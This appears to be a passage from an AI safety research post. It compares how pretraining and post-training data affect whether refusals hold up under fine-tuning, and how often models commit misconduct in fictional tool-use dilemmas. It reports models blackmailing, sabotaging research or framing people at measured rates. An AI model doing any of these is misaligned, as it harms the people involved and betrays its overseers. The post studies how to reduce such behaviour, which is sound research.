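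Safety training evidently builds refusal on details of the base model that the training data does not determine. If it created a mechanism from scratch, we would expect two rounds of safety training to produce weaknesses that differed more than they did. The result does not show which details these are. They could be representations of harm or anything else in the weights that affects training. The evidence is also limited to small models that received similar safety training.

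Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the base model within each dataset and 19% for the safety-training run. Still, when two datasets were compared using one model each, their order was wrong 23.4% of the time.

Using a single model's failure rate to estimate the average for its dataset gave a standard error of 3.44 points, so the difference between two single models has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the models in *Safety Pretraining* vary by a similar amount, the increase from 38.8% to 43.8% when training used only the safest documents could easily be chance. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is nearly four times the standard error, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts.

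### Training on reasons and advice

Broader value training doesn't require a new pretraining run. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for post-training data that would improve the behavior of Anthropic's models well beyond the situations in the data. Their main tests place the model in fictional dilemmas where it can use tools to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took such actions 22% of the time on average.

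| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the latter, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant behaved well in both of the smaller sets of dilemmas, so the difference between 15% and 3% probably comes from the reasons it gave. The advice data resembles the test less, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only replies. Training on it matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test changed the audit results much less.

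The quality of the replies mattered a lot. A Claude model wrote each reply in the advice data, then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%. The revision could have improved the advice in several ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of explaining principles.

Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct occurred because safety training covered too few kinds of situation, and that in other situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one test, it misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on the named character, much as refusal depends on the chat template's tokens.

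Two other training changes fit this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary training on harmful requests also reduced misconduct substantially, even though the tools weren't useful for those requests. This suggests that varying the setting in refusal training may help the model apply what it learns more widely.

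These successes show that broad improvement is possible, but not that it is typical, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and the advice data worked best.

### Evidence from inside the models

The results on advice and stories measure behaviour, so they could reflect either a change in how the model represents right and wrong or existing representations affecting its actions in more situations. Ordinary safety fine-tuning seems to work largely in the second way, so better generalisation alone is not evidence that the representations have changed.

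*Similar Models Learn Differently* examined the weights and activations from one run of each version and found no clear mechanism by which the safety version kept its refusals. DPO changed the weights by about 0.17% of their size in both the web and safety versions and moved the activations on harmful prompts by similar amounts, so the safety version did not keep its refusals simply because it changed less. Activations along the refusal direction did not clearly separate the two versions either.

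Tice et al. and O'Brien et al. have released models that differ mainly in their pretraining data, so others can compare the models' internals. It would be useful to give such models the same safety fine-tuning, then the same benign fine-tuning, and apply frozen probes throughout. If pretraining on safety data strengthens the link between recognition and refusal, models pretrained on it should keep more of the harmfulness signal at the end of the template than ordinary chat models do.
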